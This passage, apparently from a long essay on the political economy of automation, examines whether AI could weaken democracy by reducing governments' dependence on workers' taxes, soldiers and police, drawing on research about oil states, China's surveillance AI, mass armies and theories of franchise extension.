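| 40% | 1.6% | 3.8% |
| 20% | 1.1% | 7.4% |

Small yearly risks of collapse add up. If they stayed constant for 20 years, a democracy that got 90% of its revenue from ordinary taxes would have a 13% chance of at least one collapse. The chance would be 32% if ordinary taxes made up 60% of revenue, and 78% if they made up 20%.

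Suppose that in the worked example all the income that labor loses goes to AI owners, and that taxes on it have the same political effect as oil money. At a labor share of 40%, those taxes supply 4 of the 24 points of revenue, and ordinary taxes supply the remaining 83%. At a share of 20%, they supply 8 of the 22 points, and ordinary taxes supply 64%. Interpolating between the rows gives a democracy a yearly risk of collapse of about 0.9% at the 40% share and 1.7% at the 20% share. The higher risk is serious, at more than double the risk when ordinary taxes supply 90% of revenue, but it is far below the risk in a country that depends on oil revenue.

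The numbers are much less certain than they look. The statistical model can produce only a smooth curve, so it couldn't have revealed a threshold even if one existed. There are hints of a threshold elsewhere. Of the 29 countries where ordinary taxes supplied less than 60% of revenue, only Venezuela, Botswana and Timor-Leste counted as democracies on average, even under a generous definition. Andersen and Ross also suspect that oil governments passed a critical threshold in the 1970s, though they say they can't prove it.

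Prichard and colleagues' estimates vary widely by method. If ordinary taxes fell from 91% of revenue, as in Senegal, to 22%, as in Nigeria, one method predicts an eventual drop of 80 points on a 100-point democracy scale, and another predicts 14. Causation also seems to run both ways, since democracies find it easier to collect taxes. In countries that were already democracies, the risk to democracy came from weak ordinary taxation, and the study found no significant effect from non-tax revenue itself.

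That is mildly encouraging for rich democracies, and so is Norway, which had a stable democracy and a capable civil service before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite research by Masi and Ricciuti which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already relatively democratic didn't. Drago and Laine think few countries could copy Norway. The countries that will automate the most may be among those few. However, Norway's oil discovery left its other industries and their workers in place, while automation would replace some of those workers.

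### How AI profits differ from oil

In the data that Prichard and colleagues used, a tax on an AI company would count as an ordinary tax. They treat taxes on oil companies differently because governments collect them from a few payers who can't move elsewhere, and so don't have to bargain with the public. Whether AI taxes belong with oil revenue or with ordinary taxes probably depends on who gets the profits. If thousands of businesses use AI and share the gains, a government that taxes them still has to bargain with a large part of society. If a few AI companies keep most of the profits, the taxes they pay look much more like oil revenue.

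Those companies would be harder to tax than an oil field, which can't move. *Position* notes that multinationals can transfer ownership of software and other intangible assets to affiliates in low-tax countries and record their profits there. Countries have competed for such profits before. The average corporate tax rate across a large group of jurisdictions fell from 28.0% in 2000 to 21.7% in 2019 and has been fairly steady since, according to RegFollower. Even so, corporate tax rose from 12.3% of all tax revenue in 2000 to 17.3% in 2023 across 135 jurisdictions, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Tax revenue* (2026).

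Mobile taxpayers are the ones governments have to bargain with. Von Schiller (2017) argues in *Party system institutionalization and reliance on personal income tax* that where tax offices are weak, wealthy people pay roughly what they are willing to pay, so governments have to convince them they will get something in return. AI owners could be in that position even in countries with excellent tax offices, because their profits might be in another country. The owners would then be the taxpayers who get a say in return for their money.

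Most governments also wouldn't own the leading AI systems, which belong to private companies, mostly American or Chinese. Oil, by contrast, did its political damage once states had taken over the profits. A country that only buys AI from abroad could lose wage taxes and gain very little in return. Its government would be short of money rather than independently rich. That would hurt public services, but the government might need its remaining taxpayers more than before.

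AI profits also depend on more people than oil profits do. An oil exporter can sell to foreigners even if most of its own economy produces little. Under partial automation, AI companies earn much of their money from businesses that still employ people, and they need chip engineers, builders and electricians to expand. Those workers therefore have leverage over the companies' profits and the taxes collected on those profits.

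### Taxing AI use

In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez propose a surcharge on tokens, the small chunks of text that a language model reads and writes. AI companies commonly bill by the token. At a 10% rate, a company that sold $1 of tokens would owe the government 10 cents. The tax would go to the country where the customer is, so a country with no AI companies would still collect it. Sellers couldn't avoid it by moving their data centers, which addresses part of the mobility problem.

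Enforcement is harder because an AI company could under-report its tokens or secretly substitute a cheaper model. Under the proposal, the cloud companies that run the models would check the count against their own logs. If that failed, the AI company would be charged a standard amount for that type of model, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the model's workings. According to the paper, the first two methods need more research. The paper offers no full solution for businesses that run downloaded models on their own machines, only registries and monitoring of advanced chips. This gap would widen if AI capabilities plateaued, since existing models would keep getting cheaper to run in-house.

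Powerful governments might also object. The US threatened tariffs against countries that taxed digital services, many of which American companies provide. The paper proposes that groups of countries act together, as the EU has done with its rules on privacy and AI.

Even a perfectly enforced token tax might not replace the lost revenue. Irwin, Wu and Barez would tax only final users, to avoid discouraging investment. A firm that replaced its accountants with AI would pay no token tax, because it would be using the AI to produce something else. If households spent 5% of national income on AI services, a 10% tax would raise 0.5% of national income. Covering the 4% shortfall in the worked example would take an 80% tax. A general consumption tax would cover far more, because it would apply to whatever the firm sold, regardless of how the firm produced it.

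If a tax on AI replaced the lost revenue, the government could keep paying for schools and hospitals, but citizens would have no new way to make it do so. They could boycott AI services to reduce that revenue, but people who lived on government benefits would be paying the tax with money the government had given them, so it would lose nothing overall if they stopped.

*Position* warns that governments stop looking after people when they no longer depend on taxes from work, and compares such governments to rentier states. (It exaggerates in saying that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty.) It concludes that governments should pass its proposed tax soon, while they still have a reason to. By the same reasoning, the tax could speed up this neglect by giving governments revenue that doesn't depend on workers. A tax on businesses' use of AI would do more to preserve citizens'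 leverage, since it would make replacing people more expensive, but the proposal exempts most of that use.

How the government uses the money could matter more than how it raises it. The paper mentions sovereign wealth funds as a possible addition to token taxes. Norway's fund, which invests the country's oil income, holds over $300,000 per citizen. If a fund like that paid people directly, they would have something to live on during a strike. But the government could suspend the payments when a strike began, and people would then depend on judges and officials to refuse to go along with it.

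## How many people a government needs to enforce its orders

Governments also depend on the soldiers, police and officials who carry out their orders, and even totalitarian states have needed people to staff their security forces. A police officer told to clear a square can refuse, stand aside or join the crowd, and an official told to draw up a list of suspects can delay it for months. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government that mistreats its security forces, or the people they come from, may also provoke a coup or find nobody willing to defend it against one.

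Most citizens benefit only indirectly from the leverage that enforcers have. A student at a banned march has nothing the government needs that night, so the student depends on the government needing police officers to enforce the ban and on those officers being unwilling to do so.

### From an order to an arrest

To stop a banned march, a government has to find out who is organizing it, decide whom to act against, do the paperwork, and send people to make arrests or block the streets. Limited AI can take over far more of the surveillance and paperwork than of deciding whom to act against, making arrests, or blocking streets.

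Watching people used to take a large staff. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 full-time employees and well over 150,000 informants in a country of 16 million. China would need roughly 20 million employees and informants to match that ratio. Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, points out that surveillance once meant physically following people, and that states could store and process only a limited amount of what they learned. By 2017 China had 176 million surveillance cameras and was testing software that could identify particular voices in phone calls.

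Few people decided whom to arrest, so automating that decision would only slightly reduce the number of subordinates a ruler depends on. Better information matters more, because dictators rarely know which of their supporters are sincere. Boix expects better information to help dictators act before a revolt or coup begins and repress selectively, which costs less than indiscriminate repression and provokes less of a backlash.

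A government can use the same tools on its own security forces. An officer who is thinking of refusing an order wants to know that others will refuse too, and a government that reads its officers' messages may learn who would refuse before the officers learn this about each other. AI can therefore make refusal less likely without replacing any officers.

Software can also freeze bank accounts and cancel travel permits. Clerks who had to process 10,000 travel bans by hand could stall, but one person with the right password can issue them all through a database.

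Physical force is the hardest part of enforcement to automate. Boix mentions that governments may at some point have a completely "robotized" police force. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, a review of how automation might affect democracy, von Knebel (2026) doesn't expect drones to replace all military personnel in the near term. But a government that is good at watching people needs less force. Arresting three people at home may prevent a march that thousands of police would otherwise have to break up, and some of those police might refuse.

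### When security forces refuse

The best-known evidence that refusal matters comes from *Why Civil Resistance Works*, a 2008 paper by the political scientists Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth. It compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, nearly all of which aimed to topple a government, end a foreign occupation or win secession. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%.

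A defection counted only if security forces stopped carrying out orders on a large scale, so routine desertion didn't qualify. Among campaigns that governments met with violence, defections more than quadrupled the chances of success. If that figure refers to odds, a campaign with an even chance of winning after a defection would have had about an 18% chance without one.

That probably overstates the effect, since soldiers often change sides because they see that the government is going to fall. The data also leave out most movements that governments crushed early, which Stephan and Chenoweth call the study's major limitation. This is a serious limitation here because surveillance is most effective at suppressing movements early.

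Soldiers and police defected on a large scale in about 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns. Stephan and Chenoweth suggest that in the rest, civilians or bureaucrats sometimes changed sides instead, as in many of the 1989 revolutions in Europe. They had expected nonviolent movements to be more likely than violent ones to produce defections, but found no significant difference once they controlled for other factors.

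Nonviolent movements have since become less successful. Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, put their success rate at 65% in the 1990s and below 34% since 2010. One possible reason is that governments have become better at keeping their security forces from defecting, an explanation Chenoweth raised in earlier work (summarized in Waging Nonviolence, 2017).

By 2020, though, Chenoweth mainly blamed changes in the movements. Average peak participation in a campaign fell from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% after 2010. Organizers relied more on street demonstrations and less on general strikes, and the share of nonviolent movements with a violent fringe rose from about a third to more than half. Size matters partly because larger movements have more ties to the people a government relies on. Serbian security forces refused to fire on demonstrators in 2000,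 and professional associations in Sudan stopped cooperating with the government in 2019.

AI surveillance was too new in most countries to explain much of this decline. But the two explanations, weaker movements and more capable governments, partly overlap. Chenoweth notes that movements now organize online, where governments can more easily watch them. Some people who would have marched in 1995 may also stay home now because they expect a camera to recognize them.

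### Mass armies and the vote

Governments have needed far more people to fight wars than to keep order. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, argue that the number needed for war depended on technology. Before railways, an army had to live mostly off the land it marched through, so an army of millions would soon have starved. Railways could supply armies of up to a tenth of a country's population, and governments had to recruit from most of society to fill them. Precision weapons later made such armies less useful.

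Onorato and colleagues tested whether changes in technology explain the size of armies, using 13 great powers from 1600 to 2000. Armies grew sharply after 1859, when France first made major use of railways in a war, and shrank after 1970, around the time cruise missiles became practical. The French Revolution, which historians often credit with creating the mass army, produced no comparable jump across the great powers. The evidence that railways enlarged armies is stronger than the evidence that missiles shrank them, because countries may have bought missiles after deciding for other reasons to keep smaller armies.

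Mass armies may have helped ordinary men get the vote. *War and Endogenous Democracy* (Ticchi and Vindigni, 2008) argues that a conscript army is effective only if its soldiers are willing to fight hard. A ruling elite can promise them a share of the country's income in return, but soldiers may doubt that it will pay after the war. Giving them the vote makes the promise believable, because they can then choose a government that will keep it.

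The historical record supports only part of this. In the 19th and 20th centuries, countries with conscription were more likely than others to extend the vote to more men, but only while they were at war. Conscription had no measurable effect on other democratic reforms or on the risk of coups against democracies.

Von Knebel concludes that if drones do most of the fighting, governments will no longer have to offer political rights in exchange for military service. Partial automation could be enough to have this effect, because a government that needs 20,000 skilled operators rather than 2 million infantry can pay them well instead of offering them rights.

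There are two reasons to be less worried. The great powers' armies have been shrinking since about 1970, and the democracies among them didn't take the vote away from the men they no longer needed as soldiers. A right that people won through military service can evidently outlast the state's need for that service, at least for some decades. Drones also haven't yet replaced infantry. Ukraine was building drones by the million in 2024, but it still lowered its conscription age from 27 to 25 that year.

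### Facial recognition and protest in China

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) provide the most direct evidence on partly automated repression. They collected 9,267 reports of protests, political demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They also used nearly 3 million government contracts to identify the facial-recognition systems that police and other security agencies had bought.

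When unrest in a prefecture, a district roughly the size of a large county or small province, rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of AI there rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Places with a lot of police AI therefore often have a history of unrest, and simply comparing them with quieter places could make the technology look useless or even harmful.

Beraja and colleagues got around this by using the weather. On days when there is unrest somewhere in China, local weather such as thunder and rain helps determine where else it breaks out. The researchers estimated how much unrest the weather would normally produce in each prefecture, then checked whether it produced less where police already had more facial recognition.

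A one-standard-deviation increase in police AI reduced the weather's effect on unrest by about a quarter, so conditions that would normally have led to four incidents led to about three. Where police had also bought high-resolution cameras, a similar increase in both cut the effect by at least half. Cameras without facial recognition did not effectively suppress unrest. Neither did AI bought by public bodies such as hospitals and schools, which makes it less likely that places with more police AI were calmer merely because they had modern, well-run governments.

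Unlike the weather, the AI purchases weren't random, so prefectures that bought more AI may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The main estimate is also fairly imprecise. It is statistically significant at the usual 5% level in two of the four versions and only at the looser 10% level in the others. Beraja and colleagues say that China's political stability doesn't yet depend mainly on AI.

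The study found that a year after buying facial recognition, police departments were hiring significantly fewer officers, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. The departments still needed people, but fewer of them would have to confront crowds.

Spending on repression also helped pay for better AI. Firms were producing about 49% more software, including products for ordinary businesses, within two years of a first security contract in a place with recent unrest. Such firms also became about three times as likely to start exporting.

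A follow-up, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025), found that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely than other countries to import surveillance AI, and especially likely to buy it from China after unrest at home. Their political institutions tend to deteriorate around the same time. The imports may not be the cause, since a government that is already weakening those institutions has its own reasons to buy surveillance AI.

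### How small a loyal force could be

Automation can end the protection citizens get from officers refusing orders long before it makes police unnecessary. It only has to reduce the number of officers a government needs below the number who will obey.

Suppose a country has 200,000 soldiers and police, and 60,000 of them would fire on protesters if ordered to. If the government needs 100,000 to hold the main cities, it falls. If surveillance and early arrests cut that number to 50,000, it survives, even though its forces are no more loyal than before. The 50,000 people it no longer needs would be 0.2% of a workforce of 25 million, and every other job could still need a person.

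A force that small would be fairly cheap to buy off, as would a few thousand grid engineers. The government could also staff it with people who have little in common with the protesters. When Bahrain crushed a nonviolent uprising in 2011, many of its police were recruits from abroad, and it also brought in troops from Saudi Arabia.

The ruler would still depend on these people, perhaps more than before, since each of them would matter more and they could stage a coup. But they would probably use that leverage for themselves, as Samsung's chip workers did, and fear of a coup would give the ruler a reason to treat them well.

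Myanmar's experience suggests that citizens could lose the protection they get when police refuse orders, even if the economy still needs their work, and that this could happen without AI. After the army seized power in February 2021, doctors, teachers, bank staff and railway workers went on strike, and the economy shrank by about 18% in a year. The generals stayed in power because most of their soldiers kept obeying. But they later lost large parts of the country to armed opponents and began conscripting civilians in 2024, so they couldn't do without ordinary people indefinitely.

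Hong Kong is a milder example. Chenoweth reports that a strike by hospital workers in February 2020 led the government to close all but three of its border checkpoints with mainland China. This was a real concession to essential workers, but it did not prevent Beijing from imposing a sweeping national security law that June.

Facial recognition reduced local unrest in China by a quarter while the economy still ran mostly on human work, but that is far from making a national uprising impossible. If 1.3% of a country of 50 million took to the streets, software might identify all 650,000 of them, but the government would have nowhere to detain them. If the government survived, it could punish them later by freezing their accounts or getting them fired. Surveillance is probably most effective while a movement is still small enough for a few hundred arrests to stop it.

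East Germany shows that surveillance alone is not enough to enforce a government's orders. Its secret police, the Stasi, was one of the largest in history relative to the country's size and knew a good deal about the opposition. In October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig anyway. The security forces assembled to stop them stood aside, and nobody was willing to give or carry out the order to shoot.

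A loyal force also can't do the strikers' jobs. It can arrest organizers and frighten people back to work, but it can't easily tell whether a grid engineer is really trying to fix a fault. Such workers would keep some leverage even if the government had nothing to fear from crowds.

### Who could still refuse

Surveillance systems need people too. Technicians repair the cameras, companies supply the software and chips, power workers keep the electricity on, and officers still make the arrests. Any of them could refuse, and some would have a lot of leverage if they did.

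The officers are the most promising of these groups because their refusal takes effect at once. If technicians walked out, a camera network would probably keep working for weeks, which might be long enough to arrest the walkout's organizers. Power workers could shut the network down much faster, but they would also cut off hospitals and homes and might lose the public's support.

A supplier has little leverage when there are many others. In the data behind *AI-tocracy*, 1,095 Chinese firms had won at least one security contract for facial recognition, so one firm's withdrawal on principle would hardly affect the police. A smaller country without such an industry can buy from abroad. It then depends on a foreign company, and perhaps on that company's government, but neither has much reason to act on behalf of the country's citizens.

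Protesters can use AI too, for example to coordinate or to publicize abuses. Boix finds little evidence so far that digital technology has helped movements democratize authoritarian states. Von Knebel raises the possibility that armed drones will become widely available outside governments, which would make repression riskier for rulers. Their spread would also arm terrorists and criminals, and Chenoweth found that only 8% of violent revolutions since 2010 had succeeded.

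Boix expects laws, courts and an active civil society to prevent most abuses in established democracies, and thinks AI will do more to strengthen governments that are already authoritarian. That seems right as long as officials obey the courts. When enforcement takes tens of thousands of people, a leader who wants to defy a court needs most of them to cooperate. If a few hundred people could run the same system, the leader could replace the ones who objected.

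## Whether political rights have rested on the need for labor

Rulers may have granted the vote because they needed people's cooperation, and they may respect it now for the same reason. But evidence about why they granted it doesn't establish why they respect it now, since a right can outlast the conditions that produced it. Men's right to vote, for example, outlasted mass armies.

### Why rulers would share power

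The best-known formal theory, which Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson set out in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), is that 19th-century elites extended the vote to prevent revolution.

In the simplest version of the model, which Acemoglu and Robinson set out in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2005), a rich minority rules a poor majority that can revolt. The rich receive a share θ of all income, and a revolt would destroy a fraction μ of it. The poor now live on the remaining 1 − θ. After a revolt they would have everything that was left, or 1 − μ, so revolt pays if:

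θ > μ

(The letters mean different things in Acemoglu and Robinson's *A Theory of Political Transitions* (2001), where θ is the poor's share of assets and μ is the fraction of income that survives.)

Suppose the richest tenth of a country gets $60 of every $100, and a revolt would destroy $45 and leave the rest to the poor. The poor would then have $55 instead of $40, so they have reason to rebel. The rich could promise a 40% tax on everyone's income, shared out equally. Ignoring any damage from the tax itself, this would move $20 to the poor and leave them with $60, more than they would get from a revolt. But the rich could cancel the tax once the threat of revolt had passed. If the poor think there is only a 50% chance that the rich will keep the promise, it is worth $10 to them, and revolt still looks better. The promise prevents a revolt only if the poor think that chance is at least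 75%.

Extending the vote makes rulers' promise to redistribute believable, because the poor majority can then set the tax itself. In the version of this argument that Acemoglu teaches in *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence* (2024), people who could revolt in almost any year may never get the vote. They can already trust their rulers' promises, because breaking one would soon risk a revolt. Rulers are more likely to extend the vote when people's ability to revolt is temporary.

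Rulers can also choose repression. Democracy would cost the rich in the example $20 of their $60, so they would rather repress if that costs them less than a third of their income.

The rich in this version fear losing their property, which a crowd of unemployed people could take as well as workers could. They don't need anyone's work, but work still matters because a strike is one way to cause trouble and workplaces help people organize. All poor people gain from a successful revolt, whether or not they took part, so each is tempted to stay at home. Acemoglu and Robinson describe how Vietnam's communists dealt with this by giving land to peasants who cooperated.

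### How partial automation changes the calculation

Elsewhere in the book, Acemoglu and Robinson treat the poor as workers and the rich as owners of capital and land, so labor's share of income is 1 − θ. If automation cuts labor's share from 60% to 20%, θ rises from 40% to 80%. A revolt that destroyed half the economy would then leave workers far better off, although it would have left them worse off before automation.

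But the rich also have more to lose. Suppose automation raises the richest tenth's share of income in the earlier example from $60 to $80 of every $100, and voters would respond with a higher tax.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Income of the poor if nothing changes | $40 | $20 |
| Income of the poor after a revolt | $55 | $55 |
| Tax that voters would choose | 40% | 60% |
| Fraction of their income that democracy costs the rich | 33% | 53% |

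If the poor don't believe promises from the rich, and repression costs the rich 40% of their income, the rich concede democracy in the less unequal case but repress in the more unequal one, even though repression costs the same share in both. Cheaper surveillance would push them further toward repression, so the inequality that makes revolt tempting may not win people any concessions.

For this reason Acemoglu and Robinson expect dictatorships to become democracies mainly when inequality is moderate. They suggest that because incomes in Singapore are fairly equal, few people there have pressed for democracy, and that rulers in El Salvador and apartheid South Africa relied on force for decades because they had so much to lose.

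In a country that is already a democracy, the rich would have to overthrow it. Voters can sometimes prevent a coup by choosing lower taxes on the rich than they would otherwise want, so growing inequality might first produce a democracy that does little for its poorer citizens. Acemoglu and Robinson end their book with a roughly similar forecast. They expected democracy to become more secure, partly because education was narrowing the gap between elites and everyone else, but also to redistribute less as unions and left-wing parties weakened. AI that did educated people's work would make democracy less likely to become more secure.

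The kind of wealth elites own also affects how strongly they resist democracy. In the model, a crackdown does more damage to factories, which depend on complicated networks of suppliers, than to farmland. Landowners also have more to fear from voters, because they can't move their land abroad to escape a tax. AI is like factories in some ways, since its profits can move abroad and the chip industry is extremely complex, but a finished data center, like farmland, might keep running through months of martial law with a small staff. Citizens of a country that rents its AI from abroad would also find little of it to seize, which makes revolt less attractive to them.

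This shows the direction of each change's effect but not which effect is stronger, because nobody has a reliable estimate of how much a revolution or a crackdown would destroy in a modern economy.

### The case that automation removes democracy's supports

Ben Garfinkel's forecast that democracy will probably recede builds on this account. Garfinkel argues that industrialization gave elites less to fear from voters, because a car factory can't be usefully divided up the way a farm estate can, and because tax-funded schools gave factory owners better workers. Industrialization also gave elites more to fear from people without the vote, who now lived in cities, served in mass armies and worked in supply chains that unrest could disrupt.

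Garfinkel expects near-complete automation to undo most of this. People would live on welfare or investments, so voters would have every reason to demand radical redistribution, and elites would get nothing back from it. Garfinkel is doubtful about democracy's prospects even without this argument, since it has been common for only about 200 of the 5,000 years since the first states, and other trends of that length have reversed. (Some have lasted, of course. Christianity was once 200 years old.)

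Partial automation would erode citizens' leverage less than full automation would, since employers would still need some trained workers and unrest could still disrupt any supply chain that relies on people. But the demand for redistribution could come early, because it depends on income inequality, which could become severe while most people still had jobs.

Von Knebel argues that democracy spread because incomes became more equal and states needed soldiers and educated workers, and that it lasted because democracies tended to grow faster, win their wars and make better decisions. Research that von Knebel cites found that becoming a democracy raises a country's income per person by about 20%. If that is right, a government has reasons to keep democracy that don't depend on strikes. But von Knebel expects AI to weaken most of these advantages too, for example by helping dictatorships process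 the mass of information that overwhelmed Soviet planners.

Unlike Acemoglu and Robinson, von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main reason elites made concessions. Von Knebel argues that countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic, and that Libya's fairly well-armed rebels still needed NATO air power in 2011. This seems a poor test, because crowds, strikes and defecting soldiers have brought down many governments without much help from privately owned guns. Von Knebel acknowledges that the schooling explanation is also weak in one respect, since education took decades to pay off and any one factory owner got only a small share of the benefit.

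The same review counted 42 countries that were becoming more autocratic in 2023, when AI had replaced hardly any workers. Democracy can therefore decline while governments still need nearly everyone's work.

### What pushed rulers to extend the vote

Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands adopted democratic reforms after the revolutions of 1848 in France and parts of Germany, as Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* points out. The economists Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen tested whether this was part of a pattern, using data from European countries between 1820 and 1938. In the basic equation, which Acemoglu sets out, the share of adults who can vote depends on the share who could vote the year before, the current threat of revolution, and fixed differences between countries and between years.

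Unrest at home is an awkward measure of that threat, because people may protest when they sense that reform is already coming. Aidt and Jensen therefore used revolutionary events in neighboring countries. They found strong support for the idea that fear of revolution led governments to extend the vote, some support for an effect of war, and little for other explanations. The main weakness is that revolutions abroad can spread ideas as well as fear. News of a revolution in Paris might have convinced a Danish minister that reform was right or inevitable, without making him fear a revolution at home.

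Aidt and Raphaël Franck examined the mechanism more closely by studying a single reform, the Great Reform Act of 1832. In 1830 and 1831, English farm laborers rioted and smashed the threshing machines that were taking their winter work. Aidt and Franck counted the riots within 10 kilometers of each of 244 English constituencies. In the 1831 election, constituencies with more riots nearby elected more politicians who favored extending the vote, and Parliament passed the act the next year.

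These laborers had little to gain from withholding work that a machine could do, though they could still frighten voters. That fear led to reform, but the act mostly enfranchised the middle class, and farm laborers generally had to wait until 1884 for the vote.

Sirianne Dahlum, Carl Henrik Knutsen and Tore Wig provide the best evidence that workers in particular matter. They recorded which social groups took part in about 200 campaigns against governments between 1900 and 2006. Campaigns dominated by industrial workers or the urban middle class were more likely to lead to democracy, especially in urbanized countries, and the result was more robust for industrial workers. Campaigns dominated by peasants or soldiers did not make democracy more likely.

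That fits the view that rights rest on the need for labor, but it also fits the view that they rest on organization. Factory workers could withhold their labor, and they had thousands of colleagues in the same building to plan with. The study's evidence doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Both give reason for concern if robots reduce factory employment while AI takes over the office work of the urban middle class, although office workers who lost their jobs would at least still live in cities.

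Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman found that many democracies arose without this kind of pressure. They examined each transition to democracy between 1980 and 2000 and found conflict between elites and the masses over the distribution of wealth in just over half of them. In the rest, foreign pressure or quarrels within the elite often mattered more. Many of the transitions also took place in highly unequal countries, which the theory doesn't predict.

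Daniel Treisman studied transitions to democracy since 1800 and concluded that rulers deliberately chose to share power in at most a third of them. In about two thirds, rulers blundered while trying to keep power. For example, Argentina's generals started and lost a war over the Falkland Islands in 1982, and Chile's General Pinochet held and lost a referendum on his own rule in 1988.

Treisman's finding weakens the idea that elites calmly weighed the harm a revolt would do them against the cost of a tax. It is weaker evidence against the idea that people's power mattered. One common mistake Treisman identifies is ignoring popular unrest until it topples the government. Such a mistake is fatal only if someone can take advantage of it, so a ruler who needed few people could probably survive more mistakes.

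Fear of unrest therefore explains many transitions to democracy, though perhaps not much more than half of the recent ones. The need for labor must explain fewer, since people with no work to withhold can still cause unrest.

### Workers who were needed and had no rights

The need for labor was not enough to secure political rights in early industrial Britain. Factories needed enormous numbers of workers, but almost none of those workers could vote. In *The Varying Fortunes of Democratic Capitalism*, Boix (2023) estimates that labor's share of national income also fell, from around 60% in 1800 to 45% by 1845.

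Boix argues that the kind of labor mattered. Nineteenth-century factories employed unskilled people who were easy to replace. In the twentieth century, factories needed workers who could read instructions and repair machines, so wages rose. Better-paid workers made milder demands, and elites could therefore accept universal suffrage. If so, the effect of partial automation on democracy could depend more on how hard the remaining workers are to replace than on how many there are.

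Even an economy's need for skilled labor does not guarantee political rights. According to Boix, 28 countries had competitive elections and votes for all men after the First World War, but only 13 did by 1940. Germany and Italy stopped holding competitive elections even though their economies needed skilled labor as much as ever. Boix warns against treating the link between production and democracy as deterministic, and attributes much of the outcome to how governments respond to new technology.

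The history of the American South counts against the view that the need for labor protects workers' political rights. The region's cotton economy depended on Black workers, who gained the vote after the Civil War. Southern states then took it away with violence, poll taxes and literacy tests. The number of registered Black voters in Louisiana fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904. Planters needed Black workers as much as before, and that need gave them a reason to keep those workers powerless, because people who could vote might have demanded better pay or schools.

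An elite that needs people's work may bargain with them or coerce them. Its choice seems to depend on whether workers can organize or leave, and whether anyone else will defend them.

### Pensioners and Gulf citizens

Some groups do well even though they have little labor to withhold. Most pensioners couldn't hurt the economy by striking, yet rich democracies typically spend around 8% of GDP on public pensions, and politicians are notoriously afraid to cut them.

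Voting is an obvious explanation for why retirees keep their public pensions after they stop working. In the 2020 US election, about three quarters of citizens aged 65 to 74 voted, compared with about half of those aged 18 to 24. Leicht cites the recent cuts to America's aid agency, USAID, as evidence that small sums are not safe when the recipients have no leverage. Foreign aid took only about 1% of the federal budget, while Social Security, the public pension, takes more than a fifth and survived. This supports the voting explanation, because people who depend on Social Security can vote in American elections, unlike those who depend on American aid.

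But pensioners don't depend on votes alone. Nearly every worker expects to grow old, and many would have to support their parents if the state didn't. Retired people can also say that they paid for their pensions. China gives some idea of how pensioners fare without competitive elections. Retired urban employees there get more than 3,000 yuan a month on average, while the basic scheme that covers most old people in the countryside pays roughly 200. Contributions explain part of the difference, but kinship and respect for age apply to villagers too, and they haven't produced anything like equal treatment.

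Pensioners can also pressure a government without voting it out. In January 2005, after Russia replaced benefits such as free bus travel with small cash payments, pensioners blocked roads in protest. The government brought forward a pension increase, and many regions restored cheap travel.

Greece shows how little votes can do when somebody else controls the money. Its governments cut pensions repeatedly after 2010 to satisfy foreign creditors. In July 2015, 61% of voters rejected the creditors' terms in a referendum. Officials counted the votes correctly, but about a week later the government accepted a bailout that required further pension savings. A country that depended on a few foreign AI companies for its revenue could be in a similar position.

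Citizens of the richest Gulf monarchies live closer to how people imagine life after automation. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, only about one resident in ten is a citizen. Most citizens with jobs work for the state, and migrants do most of the other work. Oil and gas pay for citizens' free health care and schooling, and for generous help with housing.

These countries depend on those migrants to construct buildings and keep hospitals running, yet the migrants have almost no political rights and the state can deport them. When construction workers at the company Arabtec went on strike in the Emirates in 2013, the authorities expelled dozens of them. The people whose labor the economy needs have the least power because employers can always find others abroad who will take the job. Partial automation could put workers elsewhere in that position if AI let employers fill the remaining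 jobs from a much larger pool of people.

The rulers look after their citizens partly out of fear. Days after Tunisia's president fled in January 2011, Kuwait announced a gift of 1,000 dinars, then about $3,500, for every citizen, officially to celebrate national anniversaries. Over the following weeks, Saudi Arabia promised around $130 billion in spending. The rulers also have kinship ties to the leading tribes and merchants, and they need trustworthy people to staff the ministries and security forces. Von Knebel thinks that governments might copy this arrangement after automation, and that such autocracies could be unusually stable because they would have popular support.

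The benefits are not rights, however. In May 2024 Kuwait's emir dissolved parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. The government has since stripped tens of thousands of people of their citizenship, and with it much of their claim on the state. Kuwaitis who live very comfortably may still be disempowered, in the sense that they cannot stop or reverse a loss of rights.

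Both groups also live on other people's labor. Workers pay for pensions through taxes, and support them partly because they expect to draw one. Gulf citizens rely on migrants at home and on workers abroad, whose economies buy their oil. We therefore can't learn from either case how a population would fare if almost nobody's work mattered. The cases are better guides to partial automation, under which displaced people would depend on those still working. But displaced people would lack an advantage that pensioners have, because most people hope to reach old age, while a nurse with a secure job may never expect to end up like an unemployed accountant.

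### Whether rights can outlast leverage

Leicht calls the bleakest answer the "thin veneer" view. It holds that elections, welfare and charity depend on hard bargaining power and will erode once that power is gone. On this view, even people who keep their jobs lose out as those jobs become a smaller part of the economy. Carvalho (2025) argues similarly in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that rich countries built welfare states to stave off socialist revolution, and that elites would have an incentive to dismantle such reforms once they no longer depended on the masses. Carvalho presents this as an unlikely but catastrophic outcome of human-level AI combined with humanoid robots, so the argument applies only partly if many jobs still need people.

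The thin veneer view has trouble explaining why, as Leicht notes, governments kept expanding welfare while military power was shifting from mass armies to small, technically advanced ones. Leicht's "thick veneer" view is that institutions depend on more than bargaining power but can't survive indefinitely without it. On this view, they would continue for years out of habit after most people lost their bargaining power. Then the few who still had it would begin to question why they were paying for everyone else, and by the time they cut back, nobody else would have the power to stop them.

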